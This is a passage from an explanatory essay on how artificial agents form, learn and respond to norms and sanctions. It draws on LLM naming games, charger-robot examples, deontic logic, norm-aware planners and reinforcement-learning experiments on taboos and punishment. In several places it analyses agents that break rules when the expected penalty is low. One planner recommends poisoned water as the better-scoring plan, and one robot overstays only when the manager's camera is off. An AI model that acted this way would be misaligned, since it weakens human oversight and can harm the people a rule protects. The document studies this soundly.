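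*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes the second experiment, a naming game played in groups of 24 agents that all ran the same language model. Agents were paired at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but the prompt did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models, the whole group shared a name by about the fifteenth round.

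The winning name varied between runs, though some names won much more often than others. This bias could arise even when individual agents had no initial preference, because the agents responded differently to similar histories depending on which name had succeeded. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the shared name is a norm because behaviour converges, agents affect one another's scores, and different groups can settle on different names.

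They inferred this from the design of the game, since nobody had removed the payoffs to see whether the convention would fade. The lost points are also an unusual penalty, because both agents lose them when their choices don't match. Neither agent knows the other's choice when making its own, so a mismatch is not a response to a violation. The result looks more like a convention in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, which *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises as a regularity sustained by mutual expectations of conformity. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms also requires people to believe that others expect them to conform and may penalise them if they do not.

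Whether a convention counts as a norm can also depend on group size. Anagnou and Salge report a follow-up by Flint and colleagues (2026), which used pairs of competing words. The study simulated large groups from the models' measured choice probabilities. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A naming convention can therefore be a norm in a small group and social scaffolding in a large one, even though each agent chooses in the same way in both.

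### The tests at the charger

A fleet of wired robots passes the first test, since every robot leaves the charger above 80% when another is waiting. For the second test, suppose the manager abolishes all penalties and the robots treat one that has overstayed like any other. The wired robots still leave, because the circuit moves them whatever the others do. No robot ever enforced the pattern on another, so it was not socially maintained in the past either. The fleet therefore fails the second test and has no norm.

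The result changes if the engineer replaces the reflex for leaving with two others: a robot that has waited for a minute nudges the one at the charger, and a robot that feels a nudge drives away. These robots still have no beliefs or goals, but they act as if they had a stake in not being nudged. If the engineer disables the nudging, they stay at the charger. The pattern is therefore a normative regularity as Westra and Andrews define it. It fails Anagnou and Salge's third test, because every fleet with these reflexes would behave the same way. To pass, the fleet would need some record of its past, in the robots or their surroundings, that could lead similar fleets to develop different habits.

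The result for the penalty robots depends on whether the manager belongs to the group. If the robots leave only to avoid losing credits, they start to overstay when the manager stops deducting them. If the manager counts as a member, the fleet passes the second test, and it can pass the third because another manager might have chosen 90%. If the manager is part of the environment, the fleet fails because the robots are not affecting one another's stakes. Westra and Andrews let researchers specify and justify the boundaries of a community, but for artificial agents under a human manager this choice can determine the result.

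### Is this enough for a norm?

Critics can object that such a definition counts mere conditioning as a norm. Westra and Andrews accept that, by their definition, even the marches of Mormon crickets are a normative regularity. When these crickets run short of protein and salt, they march in bands up to 10 kilometres long, each chasing the cricket in front and fleeing the one behind, which may eat it. Westra and Andrews reply that some human norms, such as the one on the escalator, may work in much the same way. They also say that researchers with narrower interests can add conditions about behaviour. For example, they could study only patterns that outlast enforcement, or patterns where the group also penalises members who fail to enforce them.

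Anagnou and Salge's third test also narrows the definition, but it does not answer this objection, because it distinguishes patterns by how many outcomes are possible, while the objection concerns what happens inside the group's members. The test may also exclude too much. Westra and colleagues want any definition to cover familiar human norms such as prohibitions on violence, but a prohibition that every comparable group adopted and enforced would fail the third test for being too widespread.

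The main argument for defining norms by behaviour is that a search for human-like psychology can find only norms that work as human ones do. Anagnou and Salge point out that machine norms may overlap little with human ones, or not at all. This is a good reason to start by studying behaviour, and the history of research on animal culture supports this approach. It is a weaker argument against Castelfranchi, because his account does not require a human mind. Even the rule robot meets his condition. Westra and colleagues also say they are designing a concept for research, not analysing the ordinary idea of a norm, so their definition cannot show that his is mistaken.

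A norm in a group also does not show that any member has an obligation. If the pricing algorithms have a norm of keeping prices high, it requires each of them to do so in the sense that a smugglers' code requires silence. Few people would conclude that an algorithm owes its rival a high price, and customers would be better off if it broke the norm. The nudging robots raise a different problem. An observer can say that a robot that ignores a nudge has departed from the fleet's pattern, but the robot could not have understood that it was doing anything wrong.

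The two approaches give these verdicts on the fleets, if the manager counts as a member:

| Fleet | Normative regularity (Westra and Andrews) | Members able to have obligations (Castelfranchi) |
|---|---|---|
| Wired robots | No | No |
| Robots that nudge one another | Yes | No |
| Rule robots that nobody penalises or rewards | No, unless others maintained the pattern earlier | Yes |
| Penalty robots | Yes | Yes |

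The approaches disagree about which robots in the second and third rows have a norm. For Castelfranchi, the nudging robots have no norm because none of them can recognise one, while the rule robots have one even if nobody enforces it. Westra and Andrews would say that the nudging robots have a norm, and that the rule robots have none if nobody enforces the rule. The approaches also disagree about a rule that most robots recognise but ignore. Castelfranchi would call it a norm, but Westra and Andrews would not, because it produces no pattern of conformity.

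Westra and Andrews want to explain why a pattern of behaviour persists in a group, which an experimenter can investigate by stopping members from responding to one another. Castelfranchi asks a different question about obligation: what a norm can require of a particular agent, which depends on whether that agent could recognise the requirement and refuse to meet it. We can therefore consistently say that the nudging robots maintain a norm as a group and that none of them has an obligation to leave the charger.

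## How a sanction adds the option of accepting the penalty

A robot that drives off whenever it feels a nudge cannot decide in advance that ten more minutes at the charger are worth a nudge. The penalty robot can make this kind of decision because it weighs the credits it might lose. Suppose it is charged to 85% and another robot is waiting. It can still leave or stay, as it could before the manager introduced the penalty, but if it stays, it now risks losing some credits.

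Bench-Capon describes this change with transition diagrams, which show the possible states of a system and the actions that lead from one state to another. Regimentation removes actions from the diagram, while a sanction keeps them all and adds an agent who can impose the penalty, along with that agent's actions and the states that result. Before the sanction, staying at the charger only gave the robot a fuller battery. With the sanction, the manager can then choose whether to impose the penalty, so the robot gets a fuller battery and either keeps all of its credits or loses some.

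One of his examples, from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, concerns two machine gunners who have to hold off an enemy until reinforcements arrive. Each would rather run. The army can make that impossible by chaining them to their guns. If it shoots deserters instead, the gunners can still run, but running no longer saves them.

The robot can choose to stay, but it cannot bring about a sanction on its own. A sanction also requires a rule against staying, somebody who detects the overstay, and somebody who responds to it. Without the rule, the loss of credits would be a mistake or a theft. If the robot sent the manager ten credits unprompted, that would be a payment rather than a sanction. Accepting the penalty therefore means choosing to stay at the risk of being penalized, and counting the possible penalty as part of the cost.

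### What the robot has to work out

The manager could announce the same penalty to a fleet of wired robots. The diagram would contain the same new states, but the robots could not take them into account. To see accepting the penalty as an option, a robot needs to do four things:

- **Predict consequences.** It has to represent what would happen if it stayed, before it has stayed.
- **Link the act to the penalty.** If the robot knows only that its balance sometimes falls overnight, it cannot tell that leaving earlier would have prevented the loss.
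- **Estimate a probability.** The manager may not notice, or may notice and do nothing.
- **Compare unlike costs.** Charge, time, credits and a late delivery have no common unit until the designer or the robot supplies one.

A robot may manage some of these and not others. If it can link overstaying to the penalty but cannot estimate probabilities, it has to treat the penalty as certain or ignore it. (Agents can also learn to avoid an act that has cost them in the past, without predicting anything in this way.)

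### When the penalty is worth risking

Suppose overstaying is worth 6 credits to the robot, the penalty is 10 credits, and leaving is worth 0. Assume for now that the manager penalises every detected overstay. If the chance of detection is *q*, overstaying is worth 6 − 10*q* on average. At a detection chance of 0.5, the expected penalty is 5, so the robot stays. At 0.7, the expected penalty is 7, so it leaves. The choice switches at 0.6, the gain divided by the penalty.

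The 5-credit cost is an average. Any single overstay leaves the robot either 6 credits better off or 4 worse off. The average is a good guide for a robot that faces the choice hundreds of times, but a robot down to its last few credits, which it needs for a repair, might sensibly leave even when the chance of a penalty is 0.5.

The robot acts on its own estimate of *q*, which may be wrong:

| True chance of detection | Robot's estimate | Choice | Average result, compared with leaving |
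|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Stays | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Leaves | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Stays | −1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Leaves | 0 |

In the second row, the robot gives up an average of 1 credit each time because it overestimates the manager's vigilance. In the third row, it keeps making a choice that loses money. A dummy camera that raised the robots' estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 would clear the bay as well as a real one, at least until the robots noticed that it never caught any of them.

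The manager can make up for poor detection with a larger penalty. Bench-Capon notes that if subjects put the chance of detection at 50%, the fine may need to be twice as large to have the same effect. At the charger, any penalty above 6 credits deters overstaying if detection is certain, but the penalty must exceed 12 if the manager catches half of all overstays and 60 if the manager catches one in ten. The manager cannot take more than the robot owns, so if the robot has 30 credits, the manager has to catch more than one overstay in five.

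Mistaken penalties also weaken the deterrent. If the manager penalises, with probability *w*, a robot that leaves on time, then leaving also carries an expected penalty, and the robot leaves only if 10(*q* − *w*) is greater than 6. With *q* at 0.7 and *w* at 0.2, the difference in expected penalties is 5 credits, so the robot stays even though the manager penalises overstays as often as before.

The chance of a penalty can also depend on what other agents do. Bench-Capon adds to the gunners' problem a sniper who will shoot deserters but has time to shoot only one. If both gunners run, each has a 50% chance of survival. If only one runs, the sniper kills him and the enemy kills the one who stayed. Each gunner should therefore do what he expects the other to do. A manager who can deal with only one overstay at a time creates the same problem, because each robot has to predict the other robots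 as well as the manager.

### Planning with norms and sanctions

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents a programming language for BDI agents that weigh their goals, norms and sanctions before they choose a plan. These norm-aware agents can violate a norm and accept the sanction if this serves their interests overall.

Alechina and colleagues write a conditional obligation as a tuple ⟨*c*, *O*(*i*, *o*), *d*, *s*⟩. If condition *c* holds, agent *i* must bring about *o* before deadline *d*, or the organisation that runs the system will impose the sanction *s*. For the charger, *c* would be "battery above 80% and another robot waiting", *o* would be an empty bay, *d* might be two minutes later, and *s* would be the loss of ten credits. When *c* becomes true, the organisation sends the agent a message containing the obligation, the deadline and the sanction.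 The agent adds *o* to its goals and gives it the same priority as avoiding *s*. Alechina and colleagues state that the sanction motivates the agent, and that the agent need not find the obligatory state desirable.

The agent then schedules its plans from the highest priority to the lowest, keeping each one it can finish on time alongside those already kept. It rejects any plan that would violate a prohibition of higher priority. Suppose a robot has two minutes to clear a charging bay but needs eight more minutes of charging for an urgent delivery of medicine. If the delivery ranks above the penalty, the robot stays and accepts the penalty. If the penalty ranks higher, it leaves. Alechina and colleagues describe two extreme types of agent. A "social" agent ranks every obligation above its own goals, while a "selfish" agent does the reverse and, in the worst case, incurs every sanction in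 the system.

Once a deadline has passed, the agent drops its plan to meet the obligation, since the sanction will follow anyway. This makes sense for a paper review that is no longer useful. It would cause a problem at the charger, because a robot that missed the two-minute deadline would have no further reason to move. The manager would have to add another obligation for late robots, or use a prohibition, which in this scheme brings a new sanction each time the agent violates it.

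Priorities in this language are ranked but have no numerical values. A reviewer can say that being late for a major conference is worse than being late for an informal workshop, but not that it is as bad as being late for two workshops. One high-priority goal outweighs any number of lower ones. Alechina and colleagues accept this restriction to keep planning fast, because finding the best set of plans is NP-complete. Their scheduler may miss the best set. If three plans have equal priority and the first conflicts with each of the other two, the agent may choose only the first. If all three would discharge obligations, the agent then incurs two sanctions when it could have incurred one.

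The language also cannot represent the chance of detection. The organisation is assumed to notice every violation. Even if it did not, the agent could not weight a penalty by its probability, because a ranking doesn't specify how much more the agent values one outcome than another. A robot that ranks ten credits above eight minutes of charging will leave the charger whether the chance of losing the credits is 0.7 or 0.01.

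The planner in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) instead scores a plan by adding up the values of the goals it achieves and subtracting the penalties for the norms it violates. In the paper's example, a software agent advises a team after an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. One norm forbids the team to build a shelter within 3 units of time after a shock, with a penalty of 5. Another requires the team to stop distributing water for 2 units of time once somebody detects poison in the water, with a penalty of 10.

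Suppose that one plan achieves both goals but keeps the water flowing, while another obeys both norms but achieves only the camp goal. The first scores 25 + 18 − 10 = 33 and the second 18, so the agent would recommend distributing poisoned water. A penalty above 25 would reverse the choice. The planner works as designed, but it counts only the penalty against the violation. If the designer sets the penalty below the harm that the norm is there to prevent, the agent will accept the penalty in cases where nobody wanted it to. Shams and colleagues also assume that the penalty always follows. A designer could multiply it by the probability of detection, but with poisoned water this would make matters worse, because the expected penalty would fall while the harm stayed the same.

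### Predicting the enforcer

So far, a sanction has been something that follows a violation with a certain probability. Guido Boella and Leonardo Lesmo argued that this leaves out the enforcer's decision. Boella and van der Torre explain in *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents* that Boella and Lesmo treated the normative system itself as an agent. The system decides whether an act counts as a violation and whether to sanction it, and the agent subject to the norm tries to predict both decisions.

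Boella and van der Torre turn this idea into a definition of obligation. Applied to the charger, it says that the manager's norm obliges the robot to leave if the following conditions hold:

- The manager wants the robot to leave, and wants the robot to adopt leaving as its own decision.
- The manager would prefer that there be no violation, but if the robot stays, the manager has the goal of counting this as one.
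- The manager would prefer not to sanction anybody, but has the goal of sanctioning the robot if its staying counts as a violation.
- The robot wants to avoid the sanction.

In the charger example, suppose the manager detects 70% of overstays but lets one in five of those go. The chance of a penalty is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the expected penalty is 5.6, which is less than the robot gains by staying. A robot that knew the detection rate but assumed that detection always led to a penalty would overestimate the expected penalty and leave.

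Boella and van der Torre's own model uses rules and preferences instead of probabilities. The robot works out what the manager can observe, what the manager will conclude, and which response the manager will prefer. If the manager can see that the bay is occupied but cannot read the battery, a robot at 85% looks the same as one at 60%, which is allowed to stay. The robot at 85% can therefore expect no sanction. The model also allows exceptions by treating a permission as the manager's goal of *not* counting an act as a violation in certain circumstances. A robot charging to deliver medicine might predict that the manager will excuse it.

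The enforcer may itself be subject to norms. In one of their scenarios, a computer owner has joined a network whose rules require it to give all members access. A member asks for access, but past experience suggests that this member might damage the machine. The owner can refuse and risk temporary exclusion from the network. To decide what to do, the member has to predict the owner's response, which depends on how the owner expects the network's authority to respond. The chain of enforcers ends with an authority that nobody supervises.

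In *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) describe parents who tell their son that he will get no dessert unless he eats his vegetables. He protests and negotiates, and sometimes they give in because he has eaten some of the vegetables, it is his birthday, or they don't feel like arguing. Pigozzi and van der Torre call such interactions violation games, in which the participants settle whether a violation has occurred and what sanction will follow. They define an autonomous system as one that can play violation games.

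Predicting an enforcer in this way demands much more of an agent than estimating a frequency does, because it requires a model of what the enforcer can see, believes and wants. But if the manager is a short script that deducts ten credits whenever two sensors fire, the robot can predict it equally well with a rule about sensors. Boella and van der Torre accept that the enforcer may have no explicit goals, and that attributing goals to it can simply be a useful way to predict its behaviour. Attributing goals is most useful when the enforcer has discretion, as the parents do.

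Boella and van der Torre also repeat Boella and Lesmo's stronger claim that norms are useless without sanctions. Bench-Capon's discussion of traffic contradicts this. Once drivers know which side of the road others use, they have good reason to use the same side, even without the threat of a fine.

### Defining obligation by what follows a violation

The logician Alan Ross Anderson used the link between violation and penalty to define obligation itself. In the 1950s he added a constant *V* to the logic of necessity and possibility, to stand for a sanction or some other bad state of affairs. Writing □ for "necessarily", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", he proposed:

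*O*(*p*) = □(¬*p* → *V*)

It is obligatory that *p* if the absence of *p* necessarily brings about the bad state, *V*. For example, the robot is obliged to leave if *V* holds in every possible situation in which it does not leave. Likewise, *p* is forbidden if *p* necessarily brings about *V*, and permitted if it is not forbidden. "Necessarily" has to mean something like "given the rules in force", since the manager could have set the limit at 90%.

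The definition has some odd consequences. If *p* could not be false, then □(¬*p* → *V*) is automatically true, so it is obligatory that two and two make four. *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst, 2008) studies Anderson's 1967 version, which replaces the conditional with one that requires a real connection between its two parts. This removes the obligation about arithmetic, but other oddities remain. For example, whatever is the case ought to be permitted, so if a robot is overstaying, it ought to be permitted to overstay.

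Anderson's formula applies to states of affairs, and John-Jules Meyer thought that many of its problems came from failing to distinguish these from actions. In a system he published in 1988 and reviews in a later retrospective, Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, writes [*α*]*φ* for "after action *α*, *φ* holds". He then defines:

*F*(*α*) = [*α*]*V*

*O*(*α*) = *F*(not-*α*) = [not-*α*]*V*

An action is forbidden if performing it leads to the bad state, and obligatory if *not* performing it does. At the charger, the robot is obliged to leave if every alternative ends in *V*. The formulas can also describe sequences of actions. A robot that has to unplug and then drive off can fail by not unplugging, or by unplugging and not driving off. The obligation to do both in order is equivalent to an obligation to unplug, together with an obligation to drive off that holds once the robot has unplugged.

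Meyer's original system evaluates a sequence of actions by the state in which it ends, which led to a new paradox. Ron van der Meyden pointed out that if opening a door is permitted after killing the president, the system also permits killing the president and then opening the door. Later versions therefore also mark individual steps as acceptable or unacceptable.

### Being obliged and having an obligation

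Both definitions raise the question of how being obliged differs from having an obligation, a distinction the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made famous in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A gunman orders a man to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. If the man obeys, we would say that he was obliged to hand over the money, but not that he had an obligation to do so. For Hart, saying that the man was obliged is usually a statement about his beliefs and motives, that he expected harm and acted to avoid it. Having an obligation depends on a rule, so someone can have an obligation to report for military service even if he is certain that he would never be caught for failing to report.

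The calculation at the charger shows whether an agent has a sufficient motive to leave, which is often what a designer wants to know, but not whether the agent has an obligation to leave. Suppose a rogue robot threatens to ram any robot that stays above 80%, and the damage would cost 10 credits. If the chance of a collision is 0.7, the penalty robot leaves, just as it would for the manager. If the manager's chance of detecting the robot falls to 0.5, nothing obliges the robot to leave in Hart's sense, but the rule still applies to it.

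Whether Anderson's definition works depends on what *V* means. If *V* means that somebody actually penalises the agent, the definition is both too broad and too narrow. A gunman who always shot people who disobeyed him would create an obligation to obey, and a single unpunished overstay would show that the robot had no obligation to leave, because the penalty did not *necessarily* follow. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) mentions another well-known objection, that some obligations, such as being kind to strangers, carry no sanction.

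*V* can instead mean that a violation has occurred, whether or not anyone responds. Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, shows that the logic of most systems of this kind supports this reading. He uses the opposite constant *e*, "the good thing", and defines *p* as obligatory if *e* implies *p*. If *e* holds, everything obligatory also holds. Because *e* implies itself, *e* is obligatory too, so it holds if every obligation is fulfilled. Therefore *e* means exactly that all obligations are fulfilled, and *V* means that at least one is not.

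Unpunished violations are then no problem, and the gunman's threat creates no obligation unless there was already a duty to obey him. But the definition no longer explains obligation in terms of anything else, since it makes leaving obligatory if staying would mean that some obligation goes unfulfilled. Lokhorst also proves that in sufficiently strong systems one can start with obligation and define *e* from it, so either concept can be the starting point.

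Pigozzi and van der Torre suggest a compromise, in which *x* is obligatory when the agent *expects* that not doing *x* will lead to a violation. The boy in their example still ought to eat his vegetables even though his parents sometimes relent. If they relented most of the time, Pigozzi and van der Torre would say the norm was no longer in force. This describes fairly well how household rules lapse. It is less convincing for an individual who is unusually hard to catch. A robot that found a charger with no cameras would expect nobody to find a violation there, so it would apparently lose its obligation while the rest of the fleet kept theirs.

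Boella and van der Torre's four conditions have similar problems. They do not require the enforcer to have any authority, so a gunman who would rather not shoot, but who regards refusal as a violation and intends to punish it, seems to meet all four. They also make obligation depend on the agent's wanting to avoid the sanction. A robot whose program gave no weight to credits would therefore have no obligation under the manager's norm, however well it understood the rule. The conditions still work well as a model of what an agent must predict before it decides to accept a penalty.

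### The duty to pay the fine

A violation can create a new duty. Suppose the manager does not deduct credits automatically but orders robots that overstay to transfer ten credits themselves. The rules then include:

1. The robot ought to leave.
2. It ought to be that if the robot leaves, it does not pay a fine.
3. If the robot does not leave, it ought to pay a fine.

Suppose the robot does not leave. In standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation, the first two rules imply that the robot ought not to pay, while the third rule and the fact that it stayed imply that it ought to pay. These conclusions contradict each other, although the rules are sensible. Roderick Chisholm published a version of this puzzle in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* credits the puzzle with showing that such conditional duties need a richer logic.

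Anderson's single constant cannot express the difference that paying makes, because once the robot has overstayed, *V* is true whether it pays or not. Meyer solves this by using a separate constant for each norm, such as one for overstaying and another for an unpaid fine. Paying makes the second constant false, while the first stays true as a record of what happened. He and two colleagues also classified actions by how they change the situation, so an action that takes the agent out of a state of violation counts as an improvement.

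Another approach ranks the possible outcomes. It is best if the robot leaves and pays nothing, worse if it stays and pays, and worst if it stays and refuses to pay. The robot ought to pay *given that* it has stayed, because paying is part of the best outcome still available. While the robot can still leave, it does not yet have a duty to pay, even if it is going to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common restriction under which we can drop the condition and conclude that the robot ought to pay only once it is settled that it has stayed.

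A robot that stays and pays the ten credits still violates its obligation to leave. Standard deontic logic derives a weaker obligation, to leave *or* pay, from the obligation to leave, just as a duty to post a letter yields a duty to post it or burn it in an old example that Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss. The robot meets this weaker obligation by paying, but the original obligation can't be derived from the weaker one. If the manager had imposed only the weaker obligation, the ten credits would be a charge for extra time. Staying and paying would then violate nothing, so the robot would have no penalty to accept.

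If the robot has to hand over the credits itself, it faces the same kind of choice again, between paying the ten credits and keeping them at the risk of a larger penalty. The manager can add a second fine for not paying the first, but the robot can refuse to pay that one too. At some point the manager needs a penalty that does not require the robot's cooperation, such as cutting off its power.

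## How agents learn from penalties without knowing the rule

The penalty robot knows the rule and the penalty for breaking it, and it works out beforehand whether to take the risk. A penalty can also change the behaviour of a robot that knows neither, provided it learns by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and comes to prefer the actions that have brought the most reward. The pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied learned this way.

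### A value update at the charger

Put a learning robot on the charger. For the situation "battery above 80%, another robot waiting", it stores two numbers, which are its estimates of what staying and leaving are worth. After each choice, it corrects the estimate for the action it took:

*Q* ← *Q* + α (*r* − *Q*)

This is the update the pricing algorithms use, without the term for future profits, which is unnecessary for a one-off choice. As before, α is the learning rate, and *r* is the reward that followed the action.

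Suppose again that overstaying is worth 6 credits, leaving is worth 0 and the penalty is 10. Until now nobody has penalised the robot, so its estimate for staying is 6. Then the manager starts to penalise every overstay, and each one brings 6 − 10 = −4. With α at 0.2, the first penalty lowers the estimate to 6 + 0.2 × (−4 − 6) = 4, and the next four continue the slide:

| Penalised overstay | Estimate before | Estimate after |
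|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −0.72 |

After the fifth penalty, the robot estimates that staying at the charger is worse than leaving, so it drives off. Nothing in its program represents a rule, a manager or a violation. It would have learned the same estimates if a rogue robot had rammed it five times and each collision had reduced its reward by the same amount as a penalty. The robot therefore conforms to the charger rule without complying with it.

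If the manager misses some overstays, each missed one brings 6 credits and pushes the estimate back up. As long as the robot keeps trying both actions, its estimate for staying remains at about 6 − 10*q*, where *q* is the chance of a penalty. It therefore tends to switch at a penalty chance near 0.6, as the robot that calculates does, though it never estimates a probability. Luck matters more for a robot that always picks the action with the higher estimate. At a penalty chance of 0.5, staying earns 1 credit on average. But two penalties in a row lower a correct estimate of 1 to −0.8, after which the robot never stays again and so never learns that staying is the better choice on average.

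### What the robot cannot learn this way

The robot had to break the rule five times before it stopped, so a hundred robots that learned separately would block the charger 500 times. A manager can tolerate that, but nobody would accept the same method for a rule against driving into people. Designers can let robots make their early mistakes in simulation if the simulated penalties are similar enough to the real ones.

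The penalty also has to lower the estimated value of the action that caused it. Suppose the manager deducts the credits at midnight, when the robot is carrying a parcel down a corridor. The simple rule above would then lower the estimated value of carrying parcels. More elaborate methods pass a reward or penalty back to earlier actions, but they need many more trials, because anything the robot did in between could also have caused the penalty. Researchers call the difficulty of working out which action led to a reward or penalty the credit assignment problem.

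Announcements don't affect the learning robot. If the manager announces that the penalty will be 50 credits from tomorrow, the learning robot's estimate doesn't change until the first deduction, whereas a robot that looks ahead could respond tonight. If the manager raises the limit to 90%, the learning robot keeps leaving at 85%.

When enforcement stops, the robot's behaviour depends on whether it still experiments. If it tries staying once and nobody penalises it, its estimate rises from −0.72 to 0.62 and it goes back to overstaying. After a long run of penalties, with the estimate close to −4, this would take three unpenalised overstays. A robot that never experiments keeps leaving indefinitely. An observer might think it has accepted the rule, but it keeps leaving because it has no way to discover that the penalty has gone.

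Finally, the robot learns when penalties come, which may differ from when the rule applies. If its sensors show whether the manager's camera is running, it can estimate the penalty separately for each case and then overstay only when the camera is off.

### A poisonous berry and a pointless taboo

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated world built around the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier action caused a later result. Eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, move around a grid for 1,000 time steps and eat berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when the agent has usually eaten many other berries. From then on, each berry it eats is worth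 1 point. Each agent has its own neural network, which turns the coloured pixels around it into a move. The networks begin with random weights and have no representation of a norm, a punishment or a violation.

Agents can also fire a beam at one another, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. In a world with a taboo, an agent that eats a forbidden berry changes colour. Other agents can see this mark, but the offender cannot. Whoever hits a marked agent gains 15 points instead of losing 20, and the mark disappears. Köster and colleagues trained separate populations in three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and that taboo plus a second one on a harmless berry. They call the second taboo a "silly rule".

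The agents learned to avoid the poisonous pink berry only when eating it was taboo, because a 35-point penalty soon after the meal is much easier to link to the berry than the poison's smaller loss, which begins 100 steps later. After the early learning period, groups with the taboo also earned more in total, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment.

The silly rule also helped for a while, even though it added punishments for harmless acts. Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods. In the fourth, fifth and sixth, populations with two taboos earned significantly more than those with one, though the result for the sixth is not significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. Late in training, the populations with two taboos also ate fewer forbidden berries, although their world contained twice as many.

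The proposed explanation is that a second taboo speeds up learning by giving agents more marked neighbours to practise punishing. An agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately, but it can use the same skill to spot, chase and hit a marked neighbour whichever berry the neighbour ate. Agents can learn to avoid a punishment only once others know how to deliver it. The agents first stopped firing at unmarked neighbours, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then ate fewer forbidden berries.

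The evidence for this explanation is good but uneven. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the next fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos the correlation was −0.39, which could be chance. Köster and colleagues also put each trained agent in a room with a single object. Agents from two-taboo populations were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the pink berry, which fits the explanation.

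The designers built much of the order into the environment. It determines which berries are taboo, marks offenders and rewards agents that punish them. Köster and colleagues concede that they have not shown that punishment would evolve without such rewards. But the experiment does show that agents can learn from points to enforce a rule as well as to follow it. An agent that fires at a marked neighbour needs only to have learned that hitting a neighbour of that colour earns points. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, states that the model assumes nothing about whether agents can understand the concept of a rule. The tests in the empty room could not show whether the trained networks had formed some equivalent of that concept, because they measured only responses to colours.

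### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed the designers' list of taboos. In their worlds, an act counts as a transgression only if the group has tended to punish acts like it. Every agent receives a public record of each occasion when one agent could have fired at another, including what the potential shooter saw and whether it fired. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a second neural network that predicts from a scene whether the group would punish the agent in it.

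Agents also have a built-in incentive to punish those they expect to be punished. An agent earns a small bonus for punishing anyone its classifier gives at least an even chance of being punished, and loses twice as much for punishing anyone else. If the agents' early, random behaviour happens to punish one kind of act slightly more often than others, they learn this tendency and amplify it.

One of the two test worlds is a berry field where each colour of berry grows faster the more of it there is. Everyone gains if the group plants a single colour, but half the agents prefer red, half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. With the classifier, the most common colour came to fill more than half of the field on average, and the agents earned more than ordinary learning agents. They did not fire the beam more often, and Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the gain came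 from a change in how they used it. Some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred, because an early accident had set the pattern. In the other world, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, the classifier also raised the group's earnings.

Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the classifier from learning after 50 million steps because, when they let it continue, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They could not establish why. One possibility is that the agents had stopped doing what the group punished, so the classifier no longer received examples of it and forgot, and the old behaviour came back. Another is that agents kept firing at cooperative neighbours by accident and the classifier learned to recommend this. If the first explanation is right, the drift came from the punishment's success, unlike the drift at the charger, where the penalty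 itself had gone.

The classifier comes closer to a normative belief than anything in the learning robot, since it represents what the group disapproves of and draws on penalties that other agents received. But it only predicts who will be shot at. A gang that always attacked agents of one colour would produce the same classifier, and nothing in it could distinguish the gang's habit from a norm. The agents used the classifier to judge others, but they still learned to behave well themselves by being punished.

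Later work separated learning what a rule requires from learning to obey it. The simulations in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) have no sanctions. Agents infer explicit rules by working out which candidate rules would best explain what experienced agents do, then follow them while pursuing their own goals. Newcomers learn the rules quickly and need not break them first. The experiments leave open why an agent would obey a rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that agents with no internal aversion to breaking rules might comply because they had learned to expect punishment. Penalties would then give agents a reason to obey, while observation would teach them what the rule requires much faster than trial and error does.

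### Language models in games with penalties

A language model can also learn the rule and its penalty by reading them. If the prompt states that overstaying costs ten credits, a robot run by a language model can leave on time on its first visit. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites a simulation called Law in Silico in which agents committed fewer simulated crimes when they perceived the punishment as more severe. Researchers have found it harder to establish whether such agents will pay to punish one another and whether the punishment does any good.

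*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a public goods game, in which everyone gains if everyone contributes but each player does better by holding back. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins a group with or without sanctions, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group get 20 more tokens, which they can keep or spend. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target.

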